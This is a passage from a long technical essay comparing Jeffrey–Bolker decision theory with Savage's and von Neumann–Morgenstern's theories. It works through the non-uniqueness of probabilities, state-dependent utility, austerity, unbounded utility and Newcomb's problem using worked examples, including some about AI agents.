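The sceptic is right that an expected-utility maximizer fits the ranking, but several different ones fit it. They all rank the events the same way, so they act alike when their options are events they have already ranked. They may act differently when somebody offers them a gamble at stated odds.

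### Events as arrows

The transformation is easier to see in a picture, which the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant developed from an observation by Vladimir Nesov. Each event A is drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (P(A), P(A)V(A)), so the arrow's slope is V(A). If A and B are incompatible, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". Its slope lies between the other two slopes, which is the averaging axiom.

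Of two events, the preferred one has the steeper arrow. Stretching, slanting or rotating the picture preserves this order, provided the change doesn't reflect the picture and every arrow still points to the right. The condition that ad − bc is positive excludes reflections, and an arrow pointing left would represent a negative probability. In the rent example, the transformation slants the picture sideways. Each arrow keeps its height, but the arrow for a fall extends further right and the arrow for a rise extends less far.

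Demski illustrates rotation with a traveller at a fork. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (value 1) and the right path to badlands full of bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a fairly nice village (0.5) and the left path to a fairly nasty swamp (−0.5). The traveller thinks the two worlds equally likely and has no idea which path he will take, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The last two columns give the result of rotating the arrows 30° anticlockwise and rescaling the probabilities to add to 1.

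| Event | P | V | P, rotated | V, rotated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| He takes the left path | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| He takes the right path | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

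He goes left under both descriptions. But the original traveller thinks his choice of path is independent of which world he is in, while the rotated one thinks there is only a 25% chance of Left World if he goes left and a 69% chance if he goes right. Some readers took this as a sign that something had gone wrong. Demski accepts it as a counterintuitive consequence of the axioms. I think he has to, because a ranking of events does not contain the information that the path and the world are independent, so we would have to learn that from another source.

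The rotation cannot go on indefinitely. The arrow for the golden city starts at 45° and ends at 75°, and another 15° would make it vertical, with a probability of zero. Bolker describes which transformations are allowed by asking which weighted sums of P and PV are positive for every event. Each of these sums, once rescaled, could serve as the probability. If only multiples of P qualify, the probability is unique. Otherwise there is a range of candidates, and the transformation moves between them.

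If we switch from one pair of probability and utility functions that fits the ranking to another, the probabilities of two equally good events are multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking fixes how likely they are relative to each other. An event exactly as good as the certain event keeps its probability, which is why both tenants give 1/2 to an unchanged rent.

In finance, too, different combinations of probability and value can lead to the same choices. Suppose a household thinks a flood has a 10% chance, and an extra pound would be worth three times as much to it after a flood as otherwise. When it considers small bets, it gives the flood a weight of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and no flood a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, or 25% and 75% of the total. It therefore makes the same small bets as someone who values a pound equally in both cases and thinks a flood has a 25% chance. That 25% is a risk-neutral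 probability, and traders use such probabilities to price derivatives (contracts whose payout depends on the price of something else).

Redescribing the cautious tenant as the neutral one is similar, since it removes caution from the values and instead assigns higher probabilities to bad outcomes. But the household's two descriptions agree about every small bet, whereas the tenants disagree about a coin toss. Also, a market that prices a claim on every state determines a single set of risk-neutral probabilities, because such claims are gambles, but a ranking of events contains no such prices.

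### Ways to make the description unique

Critics have long objected to the lack of uniqueness in Jeffrey's theory. Joyce (2000) replies in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that the problem "can be finessed". All the known ways of doing so either add something to the ranking or restrict which rankings are allowed.

One restriction is that desirabilities be unbounded both above and below. With the certain event worth 0, the factor 1 + cV(A) must be positive for every event. If some events are arbitrarily good, a negative c would make the factor negative for some of them, and if some are arbitrarily bad, a positive c would do the same. So c must be 0. In the picture, the arrows come arbitrarily close to vertical in both directions, so any rotation would push some of them past vertical. Unboundedness on one side is not enough, because the counting agent, whose values have no upper limit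 but never go below 0, still has other descriptions with a positive c.

Mongin and Baccelli find the restriction artificial and object that it applies to the numbers when it should apply to the preferences. It also excludes many ordinary agents, such as the tenant, who has a best and a worst case but does not seem irrational. Savage's theorem yields a bounded utility function, as *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes, so this remedy is not available for the agents his theorem describes.

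A second remedy is to ask about beliefs separately. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, has the agent rank events both by preference and by likelihood, and requires the two rankings to fit together. The probabilities are then unique, and the values are unique up to the choice of a unit and a zero. For the tenant, it would be enough to ask whether a fall and a rise are equally likely. If she says they are, she is the neutral tenant, because the transformed probabilities (1 + c)/4 and (1 − c)/4 are equal only when c is 0.

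Using a separate likelihood ranking has a philosophical drawback. Decision theorists in Savage's tradition want to derive beliefs from preferences, and Mongin and Baccelli regard such a ranking as a departure from that programme. Joyce departs from it deliberately because he thinks it a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire, partly because theorists who try it have to demand implausibly rich preferences. The departure matters little to an agent's designer, but it matters to an observer who has only the agent's choices as evidence.

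The remaining remedy is to add gambles, which Jeffrey–Bolker agents need not otherwise rank. A single fair coin with unequal prizes is enough, as the landlord's offer showed. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, gets the same effect without stated chances by adding conditionals, such as "if it rains, the rent falls". He treats Savage's acts as several conditionals joined by "and". When the certain event is worth 0, the prospect "if it rains, the rent falls, and if it doesn't, the rent rises" has the value

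P(rain) × V(rain and a fall) + P(no rain) × V(no rain and a rise).

Bradley finds the probabilities with a method borrowed from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose the tenant doesn't care about the weather in itself and is indifferent between "a fall if it rains, a rise if it doesn't" and "a rise if it rains, a fall if it doesn't". Then she must consider rain and no rain equally likely. If she is also indifferent between either arrangement and an unchanged rent, she is the neutral tenant, and if she prefers the unchanged rent by the right margin, she is the cautious one. Bradley proves that preferences over a rich enough set of conditionals fix the probabilities completely and the values up to a choice of scale.

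Being "rich enough" is a demanding requirement. One of Bradley's conditions is that for any two prospects there is a third whose value is the sum of theirs. Adding a good prospect to itself repeatedly would then produce values without limit, although Bradley says that a bounded version is possible with harder mathematics. Another condition is that some accompanying circumstance can always offset the difference in value between two prospects, which he admits is far from weak. Joyce attacks a similar assumption in the decision theorist Peter Fishburn's work, arguing that no act could make somebody indifferent between an asteroid that destroys all life and a thousand years of peace.

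Bradley wants the probability of "if it rains, the rent falls" to equal the probability that the rent falls given that it rains. Results going back to the philosopher David Lewis show that this equality cannot hold in general if conditionals obey the same logic and laws of probability as other propositions. Bradley therefore gives conditionals their own logic, so they are not ordinary events, and the uniqueness comes from outside the algebra that Bolker started with.

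One can also leave the ambiguity unresolved. In the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one reply calls the ambiguity a built-in form of imprecision. On that reading, the tenant has no exact probability for a fall, only a range from 0 to 1/2, and no settled attitude to the coin toss. This is coherent, but the imprecision is odd because it ties beliefs to values. Each lower probability for a fall comes with a higher value for it, so an observer can't vary one while holding the other fixed.

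### Which statements survive the transformation

Mongin and Baccelli use the ambiguity to object to Bradley's larger project. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley asks what extra conditions would turn Jeffrey's theory into standard expected utility, so that he can judge how demanding the standard theory is. He states those conditions in terms of P and V. But if many pairs of P and V fit the same ranking, a condition should count as a claim about the agent only if it holds for all of those pairs or for none.

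The expected-utility formula fails this test. Take the conditional prospect about rain and the rent, and suppose rain has a probability of 1/2 and does not affect the value of anything else. For the neutral tenant, the formula gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0. For the cautious tenant, the probability of rain is still 1/2, because rain is as good as the certain event, but the formula gives 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × (−2) = −2/3. An unchanged rent is worth 0 to both. So the formula ranks the prospect level with an unchanged rent for the neutral tenant and below it for the cautious tenant, although the two descriptions represent the same preferences over events. Mongin and Baccelli point out that the formula is preserved only if the probabilities stay the same and the values change at most in their unit and zero point.

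The averaging formula passes the test because it holds for every pair in the family. Statements such as "the tenant thinks a fall more likely than a rise", "the traveller thinks the path and the world are independent" and "the tenant is averse to risk" fail because each is true under some pairs and false under others.

The objection is correct about Bolker's original theorem, but it has less force against a version with more inputs. Mongin and Baccelli allow that Bradley can avoid it by using Joyce's likelihood ranking, which he says in his book he will draw on, though they doubt whether he does and whether he would accept the philosophical consequences. Bradley's 2006 theorem offers another way to avoid the objection, since preferences over conditionals fix P and V before anyone writes down the expected-utility formula. But he can't claim both the modest assumptions of Bolker's theorem and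 the unique probabilities of Savage's.

### Savage's probabilities rest on a convention

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane argued in 1990 that Savage's axioms do not really determine an agent's probabilities. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) sets out the argument. An act's expected utility is a sum, over states, of probability times utility. If we double the probability of a state relative to the others and halve the utility of everything that happens in it, the products stay in the same proportions. So for any probabilities that are above zero for every state, there are utilities that reproduce all of the agent's preferences among acts.

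The new utilities depend on the state, so the same prize may be worth more in one state than in another. Savage's theorem picks out a single probability only because it is restricted to utilities that don't depend on the state. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls this restriction a convention that the axioms don't imply and that has no consequences for choice.

An example with two currencies, which Baccelli adapts from Schervish and colleagues, shows how arbitrary the convention can be. Suppose somebody is indifferent between receiving a dollar if E happens and receiving a dollar if it doesn't. If we assume a dollar is worth the same either way, E has probability 1/2. But suppose a dollar buys one euro if E happens and only half a euro if it doesn't. If we assume instead that a *euro* is worth the same either way, the same indifference gives E probability 1/3. The person's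 behaviour is the same in both accounts, which differ only in the currency we chose to measure value.

Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a less artificial example. A man is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference implies that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. If money is worth three times as much to her when he is well, it implies 75%. Savage called this difficulty serious in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Anyone who infers a language model's beliefs from its choices faces the same difficulty.

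So both theories need something beyond preferences to get unique beliefs, and it would be unfair to count this against Jeffrey alone. But the ambiguity matters more for prediction in Jeffrey's theory. All the rival descriptions of a Savage agent rank every act the same way, including every bet on the states, so an observer who picks the wrong one still predicts those choices correctly. Rival descriptions of a Bolker agent rank only events the same way, so an observer who mistakes the cautious tenant for the neutral one will mispredict the tenant's choice about the coin toss.

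Even the Savage descriptions imply different choices if the options are unusual enough. Under the 90% description, taken literally, the wife's utility depends only on money, so she would pay nothing for a treatment that made her husband's recovery more likely, whereas under the 75% description she might pay a lot. Many theorists have concluded that choices can reveal beliefs only when the agent can influence which state occurs. Baccelli disputes that such influence is necessary, and argues that the problem is less severe for some theories that depart from expected utility.

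Tsakas's solution uses ordinary bets but adds an event that the wife doesn't care about once she knows whether her husband has recovered. Suppose he has entered a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo, and she knows these odds. If he recovers, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever he got, so her bets on drug against placebo, payable only if he recovers, reveal how likely she thinks each is in that case. The same goes for bets payable only if he doesn't recover. To use made-up numbers, say she gives the drug a probability of 60% if he recovers and 20% if he doesn't. These average out to the known 50% only if she gives recovery a probability of 75% overall, which means she gives it 60% if he got the placebo. Tsakas still needs an assumption about what she values, but it is much easier to believe than the assumption that she values money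 equally whether or not her husband can walk.

The same idea resolves Bolker's ambiguity. "He recovers with the drug" and "he recovers with the placebo" are equally good, so a ranking of events already fixes their relative probability. The ranking leaves c open, but one accepted chance fixes it if that chance concerns an event that is better or worse than the certain event. If the tenant reads in the newspaper that a quarter of local rents will fall, and takes 1/4 as her own probability of a fall, she is the neutral tenant and will be indifferent to the landlord's coin.

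## What each theory requires an agent to compare

The landlord's coin toss revealed a difference between the two tenants because it was a gamble, and Bolker's theory does not require an agent to rank gambles. Savage's theory and von Neumann and Morgenstern's require an agent to rank all gambles, including many that no landlord could arrange.

### Thirty-six ways to make an omelette

In one of Savage's examples, John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette, and John must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Gaifman and Liu set out his options in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*.

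| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Savage's theorem requires John to rank every function from states to consequences. With two states and six consequences, there are 6 × 6 = 36 functions, and John can perform three of them. Six more assign each state a consequence that could occur in it, but John has no way to produce the combination. One of these gives him a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with no saucer to wash. To bring this about, he would have to know the egg's condition without breaking it.

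The other 27 acts include a consequence that cannot occur in its state. Among them are the constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. One constant act yields a six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu grant that John can imagine such a miracle, but they object that he also has to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside his real options.

Savage uses the imaginary acts to measure beliefs. To find out whether John thinks the egg is more likely to be good or rotten, Savage compares two bets with the same prizes, one that pays if the egg is good and one that pays if it is rotten. John's ranking of his three real options is not enough to determine this, because it also depends on how much he minds washing a saucer. Savage's theorem yields a single probability partly because it uses all these bets, whereas Bolker's may leave many possible.

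Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory attaches outcomes to chances instead of states, and it requires an equally broad range of comparisons. *There are no coherence theorems* states the independence axiom for all lotteries and for every probability between 0 and 1. Somebody who prefers fine weather tomorrow to rain must therefore rank a lottery that gives exactly a 37% chance of fine weather. Broome points out that a coin toss cannot determine the weather, so the person has to imagine an offer that nobody could make.

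In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, John ranks events. If he thinks all six combinations in the table are possible, they generate 63 possible events, more than he has to rank under Savage's theory. But each of them could be true, and ranking them doesn't require him to imagine eggs behaving differently.

Savage's theorem can also be proved from weaker assumptions. Gaifman and Liu prove that if acts have only finitely many consequences, two constant acts of unequal value are enough. For John, these could be two cash prizes that he could receive whatever the egg's condition. But Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's rule that acts can be cut and pasted, so if f and g are acts, "f if the egg is good, g if it is rotten" is an act too. Cutting and pasting John's three options gives nine functions. These exclude the 27 functions with impossible omelettes but still include the act that requires him to know the egg's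 condition in advance.

### The argument from austerity

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein generalize this complaint into a requirement they call austerity. A model of an agent should include only events that the agent thinks are genuinely possible. Savage's theory violates austerity because it requires the agent to rank acts such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Herrmann and his coauthors quote Bolker, who thought it unreasonable to ask people "to express preferences about events or lotteries" they feel cannot occur.

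The strength of the argument depends on where the ranking comes from. If a theorist has to ask John for his preferences, John's answers about impossible omelettes may be guesses, and the theorem would then derive his beliefs from those guesses. But a program that already has probabilities and utilities can calculate a number for the act with the war and the aliens as easily as for any other, and ranking that act has no effect on what the program does.

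Austerity also restricts reasoning about what might have been. Suppose somebody must choose between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and then between two similar rooms. She finds the first room she enters empty and says she should have entered the other one. She is now certain that she didn't, so a strictly austere model cannot include the event that she did. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the useful part of her regret concerns the next pair of rooms, where what she has learned may help her. They accept that some counterfactuals can't be reinterpreted this way.

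### Savage's small worlds

Savage applied his theory to "small worlds", simplified problems like the omelette that leave out most of what a person cares about. He did not expect anybody to rank functions defined on complete histories of the universe. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) objects that adding detail to a small world can change the decision. Savage's ideal rules this out by supposing that the agent has already taken everything implicitly into account. The paper calls such changes "a fact of life" and proposes that an agent should enlarge its model as it deliberates.

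Suppose that, in a larger version of the omelette problem, a rotten sixth egg suggests that the whole carton is old. A safe five-egg omelette is worth 8, one that makes the family ill is worth −12, and the chance of illness is 5% if the sixth egg is good and 20% if it is rotten. The omelette is then worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 12 = 7 if the sixth egg is good and 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 12 = 4 if it is rotten. Savage requires a consequence to have the same utility in every state, so "five-egg omelette" is not detailed enough to be a consequence. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage told Aumann that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of such difficulties.

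The obvious fix is to split the consequence into a safe omelette and a harmful one, and to add states that specify whether the eggs are harmful. The utilities, 8 and −12, then no longer depend on the state. But John must now rank an impossible act, one that gives him a harmful omelette even when all the eggs are safe. More detailed consequences make Savage's assumption that utility is independent of the state more plausible, but they also increase the number of impossible acts an agent must rank.

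Demski thought that small worlds, properly worked out, lead to something very like Jeffrey–Bolker theory. People who use small worlds need a way to extend one that proves inadequate and a way to keep different ones consistent with each other. In the omelette problem, the averaging formula does both. It gives the values 7 and 4 before anyone considers illness, and it constrains how those values split afterwards. Demski is right about the resemblance, but a defender of Savage could reply that the same calculation is ordinary expected utility in a larger world. The two disagree about whether there has to be a largest world, in which every consequence is final, though John can make his choice in the omelette problem without settling that.

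Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues instead that people construct small worlds, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares a decision to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be good or bad, which helps explain why Savage's requirement seems harmless in some cases and absurd in others. A casino can attach a cash prize to any event, but nobody can attach a six-egg omelette to every event.

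### When values have no upper limit

The size of the domain also affects which utility functions are allowed. Suppose an agent's possible worlds are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent gives world n a probability of 1/2^n and a utility of 1.5^n. The last two columns of the table describe a lottery over the same worlds, in which world n has a chance of ½ × (2/3)^n.

| World | Agent's probability | Utility | Product | Chance in the lottery | Chance × utility |
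| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2.25 | about 0.56 | 2/9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3.375 | about 0.42 | 4/27 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | about 57.7 | about 0.06 | about 0.009 | 0.5 |
| all | 1 | | 3 | 1 | infinite |

Under the agent's own probabilities, the expected utility is 3. Because all the utilities are positive, an event A can be worth at most 3/P(A), so every event has a finite value. If coin tosses that the agent doesn't care about divide each world endlessly, the agent satisfies all of Bolker's axioms.

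The lottery is a version of the St Petersburg game. Every world adds 0.5 to its value, so the value is infinite. An infinite value conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. If the lottery is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, the axiom requires that some mixture of the lottery and Z be worse than Y. But any positive chance of playing the lottery makes the mixture infinitely good. The conflict arises only if the agent must rank lotteries with infinitely many prizes, so a version of the theory restricted to finitely many prizes permits unbounded utility.

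Savage's theory has no such restriction. His axioms require that the states can be divided into events with probabilities 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on. Every function from states to consequences is an act, so one act assigns world n to the nth event. Replacing world 1 with world 2 makes the act strictly better according to the axioms, but both acts have infinite expected utility. By Savage's theorem, expected utilities match the ranking, so utility must be bounded, as Fishburn proved.

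The sceptic can still correctly say that the agent in the table maximizes expected utility, but Savage's theorem does not apply to that agent.

Jeffrey–Bolker theory allows this agent only because the agent is certain that nobody will ever run the lottery and deliver the prizes. If it gave somebody doing so even one chance in a billion, that event would have infinite value, which the averaging axiom excludes. Such certainty is a strong conviction for an AI that treats what people tell it as evidence, and an agent with bounded values doesn't need it.

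A theory can also keep values on outcomes but change which acts it includes. *Utility need not be bounded* modifies Savage's axioms so that every model of the old axioms still satisfies the new ones, but so do some models with unbounded utility. It admits the St Petersburg game as a "second-class" act with infinite utility, much as mathematicians accept functions whose integrals are infinite. The new axioms exclude a version of the game in which prizes alternate between gains and losses, without mentioning utility, which is constructed from the axioms only afterwards. Bounded utility therefore follows from how many acts Savage asks the agent to rank, not from putting values on outcomes alone.

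Ranking every act causes trouble even when utility is bounded. *Savage Without Monotonicity* traces the problem to the finitely additive probabilities that come with Savage's full domain. The button from the discussion of ultrafilters illustrates this. An agent gives a probability of 1/2 to somebody pressing it eventually, but zero to a first press on any particular day. A free ticket gives the agent a prize of 1/n units of utility if the first press is on day n. The prize exceeds 1/100 only if the first press comes in the first 99 days, which has probability zero, so the ticket is worth at most 1/100. The same argument works for any other positive number, so the ticket is worth nothing, and the agent is indifferent to having it despite thinking it has an even chance of winning a prize.

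*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* reports that Savage's axioms usually produce ties like this, in which one act is at least as good as the other in every state and better in some. Bolker's continuity axiom excludes the beliefs behind the example, but Demski's version of the theory allows them.

### What Bolker's theorem costs

Bolker's theorem requires every event in the algebra except the impossible one to have positive probability. Mongin and Baccelli object that events of probability zero matter in game theory and whenever a single agent makes a sequence of choices.

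For example, a shop is certain that no rival will open across the street, because any rival would expect a ruinous price war. The rival's decision depends on what the shop would do if the rival opened, so to analyse the game we need to know whether the shop would then prefer a price war or a shared market. But the shop gives "a rival opens" a probability of zero, so Bolker's theory assigns no value to either response.

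Savage's theory does somewhat better. It ranks two plans as equal if they differ only in what the shop does after a rival opens, but it still assigns utilities to the outcomes, so the shop can compare a price war with a shared market once the rival is there. If the result also depends on how much cash the rival has, the shop needs probabilities conditional on the rival opening, an event of probability zero, and Savage's theory doesn't supply them. In *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, Siniscalchi (2026) departs from expected utility to identify such beliefs. Joyce proposes a similar addition to Jeffrey's theory, taking conditional probabilities as basic and defining them even when the condition has probability zero. The objection is sound, but expected-utility theory also has to be modified to handle these cases.

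The argument from austerity also has a gap. Bolker's theory leaves out what the agent thinks impossible, but it also leaves out some things that the agent thinks could happen, because an event of probability zero may be possible. The dart in the earlier example has to land somewhere, yet every exact position has probability zero and is missing from Bolker's algebra. A commenter on the essay by Herrmann and colleagues made the same point about the constants of physics.

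The requirement that the algebra be complete and atomless has a better defence. No person or computer has preferences about infinitely many events, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the missing ones could be filled in without contradiction. Joyce thinks this justifies both of Bolker's structural conditions but can't justify constant acts, because they would introduce things that a reasonable agent may regard as impossible.

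Savage's theory also has strong structural conditions, including infinitely many states, but its users have more alternatives. Mongin and Baccelli mention a theorem by Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann that needs only finitely many states, whereas the finite versions of Bolker's theorem don't establish how far the probabilities are unique. Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's approach can work with a countable algebra of events.

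Impartiality is harder to defend. Mongin and Baccelli find no reason for it apart from the need to derive a probability, and Jeffrey and Bolker admitted roughly the same. The axiom is at least austere, because it requires an agent to compare only possible events. But the agent that weighted cubed differences was also austere, and it satisfied averaging without being impartial, so anyone who accepts the argument from austerity still needs another reason to accept Bolker's theory. A designer who specifies an AI's probabilities and desirabilities directly does not face this problem.

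### Choices that only one theory covers

An agent that is deliberating normally thinks each of its options is possible. A travel assistant choosing between a train and a flight that the airline may cancel can use either theory. Savage's theory also requires the assistant to rank arriving by plane on a day when no planes fly, but it will never face that choice. The theories cover different choices only in less ordinary situations.

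| Situation | Savage | Jeffrey–Bolker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody offers a gamble that the agent was certain nobody would offer | the ranking already includes it | no value until the agent revises what it thinks possible |
| Something happens that had probability zero | utilities for outcomes, but no updated probabilities | neither values nor updated probabilities |
| Values have no upper limit, but the agent's expectation is finite | excluded | covered |
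| The agent can leave part of a plan open | needs states that settle how the plan turns out | the value is an average over the ways it may turn out |

The gamble in the first row must be one the agent had completely ruled out. Suppose a user tells an AI that a random-number generator will decide which of two drafts to delete, and asks whether it would rather choose a draft itself. If the AI had given such an offer even a tiny probability, the offer was already an event in its algebra and had a value. An agent that learns from experience has good reason not to rule out whole kinds of offer, so this gap should seldom affect what it does. The gap matters more to a researcher who asks the AI to compare gambles that the AI believes nobody will ever run, because Jeffrey–Bolker theory doesn't require the AI to have an answer.

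The last row describes something AI agents routinely do when they delegate. The travel assistant may tell a booking program to reserve "the train or the flight, whichever you find first". If the assistant thinks the program will book the train with probability 0.8 and the flight with probability 0.2, and a booked train is worth 5 and a booked flight 10, the instruction is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. To treat the instruction as one of Savage's acts, the assistant must add states that determine which booking the program would find first. It then also gets 6, if it can say what those states are.

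## Treating the agent's own actions as events

Savage's theory requires an agent to rank many arrangements that it thinks impossible, yet it cannot represent the agent's ordinary beliefs about what it will do. Savage's probabilities apply only to states, so taking the umbrella has no probability. In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, taking the umbrella is an event like any other, and the walker gave it a probability of 0.4.

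### The argument from richness

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein count this against Savage. They ask for richness as well as austerity, meaning that a model of an agent should include every event the agent can meaningfully consider, even events about itself, such as "I will pick up the pen". An agent that is part of the world it reasons about will have many beliefs about such events.

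The commenter who wanted to stretch Savage's terms replied that a state can be anything that, together with an action, determines the consequence, even if it isn't a state of the external world. If the walker is deciding today whether to buy waterproof shoes, "I will take the umbrella tomorrow" can be a state and so have a probability.

The reply works for tomorrow's choice but less well for the choice she is making now. If "she takes the umbrella" is a state, Savage's theory requires her to rank acts that, in that state, have her leave the umbrella behind. Her states could instead describe her habits, or a friend's forecast of what she will do, but those are only evidence about her choice. A modeller can therefore make Savage's theory as rich as Jeffrey's, but doing so adds more of the impossible combinations that austerity excludes.

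Jeffrey–Bolker theory also leaves something out, since it doesn't specify which events are the agent's options. In the umbrella problem, "it stays dry" has a desirability of 8.4, higher than that of taking the umbrella (6) or leaving it (7). A rule that told the walker to bring about the most desirable event would be useless unless her options were specified first. *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) identifies this gap and tries to fill it using only the agent's own attitudes. On this proposal, an agent regards itself as controlling a set of alternatives if the probabilities it gives them track their desirability. The walker becomes more confident that she will leave the umbrella when leaving it looks better, but she doesn't become more confident of dry weather when dry weather looks better. Savage's theory doesn't have this gap, because every decision problem comes with a list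 of acts.

### Newcomb's problem

If acts and states have a joint probability, an act can be evidence about something it cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Whichever the agent chooses, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it. Let utility equal dollars, and suppose the agent initially thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both.

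| World | u | Probability given the act | Probability with the contents held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes one box, which is full | 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Takes one box, which is empty | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Takes both, closed box full | 1,001,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Takes both, closed box empty | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The desirability of taking one box is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000. The desirability of taking both is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest desirability, which here is taking one box. Taking one box would be excellent news because it would indicate that the box is full.

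The money is already in the box or it isn't, however, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If we hold the contents fixed, one box has an expected utility of 500,000 and both boxes have 501,000. The advantage is 1,000 whatever the probability that the box is full. Causal decision theory recommends both boxes for this reason. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives its formula as

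U(A) = the sum of P(K)u(A, K) over the hypotheses K,

where each K specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. Here there are two such hypotheses, "the closed box is full" and "the closed box is empty".

Both calculations use the same four worlds and the same utility for each. They differ only in the probabilities used to average those utilities, so the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about the decision rule, not about whether values belong on outcomes or on events.

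Savage's framework doesn't force an agent to take both boxes either. If the states are "full" and "empty", taking both is better in each state. But suppose a modeller chooses the states "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. Taking one box then yields $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, and the expected utilities are 990,000 and 11,000 again. Savage's axioms allow these states, although a causal decision theorist will object that the agent's choice affects whether the predictor was right. According to *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard had to exclude them by adding a condition that the agent is certain the states do not depend on what it does.

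In the same work, Joyce shows that Jeffrey's framework can support both rules, using a theorem about probabilities and desirabilities under a supposition. An agent can suppose that it takes both boxes as if it had just learned this, in which case the closed box is probably empty. Or it can suppose that it takes both while everything its choice doesn't affect stays the same, which leaves the probability that the box is full unchanged. Evidential decision theory evaluates acts under the first kind of supposition (learning), and causal decision theory under the second (intervening). In each case desirability is an average of the same u, because Joyce assumes as an axiom that supposing something never changes the agent's basic desires. He concludes that the two rules share one theory of value and disagree about the standpoint from which to judge an act.

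The framework does affect how easily a designer can represent the relevant evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealized learning agents that predict their own actions together with what they will observe. When such an agent meets another built from the same base model, its own choice is evidence about the other's. Two identical copies can therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect), because each reasons that its copy will probably do as it does. The joint prediction represents this correlation, but the agents cooperate only because they also use an evidential decision rule, and a causal agent with the same joint probabilities would defect.

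### Acts that the agent is certain it will not perform

One difference does come from the framework. In the umbrella problem, the probability of taking the umbrella was 0.4, and it cancelled out of the value of taking it. Any other probability above zero would also have cancelled. But if the walker is certain that she will leave the umbrella, the calculation becomes 0/0, and "she takes it" has no desirability. Savage's formula never divides by the probability of an act, so it still gives taking the umbrella a value of 6.

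Jeffrey's critics also objected that deciding on an act A seems to destroy the preference behind the decision, because once A has probability 1, it is exactly as desirable as the certain event. Jeffrey answered that we should compare the agent's desirabilities before and after A becomes certain. Joyce accepts this answer but thinks it is incomplete. Someone who is certain to take the train may still think that flying would have been better than driving, and that comparison requires current desirabilities for two acts that both have probability zero.

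People are seldom so certain about what they will do, but a computer program might be. A standard Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent should therefore already know its action if it knows its own source code. They illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If the agent knows that it will take the $5, the desirability of taking the $10 is 0/0, so it cannot use this calculation to discover its mistake.

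Savage's theory gives the $10 option a value of 10 only because someone has already specified what each act yields. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about decision problems in general. Describing one requires dividing the universe into an agent and everything else, with a gap where different agents could go, and they think making this division is most of the work of describing the problem. An embedded agent has to work out for itself what each action would yield, using its knowledge of a world in which it takes only one of them.

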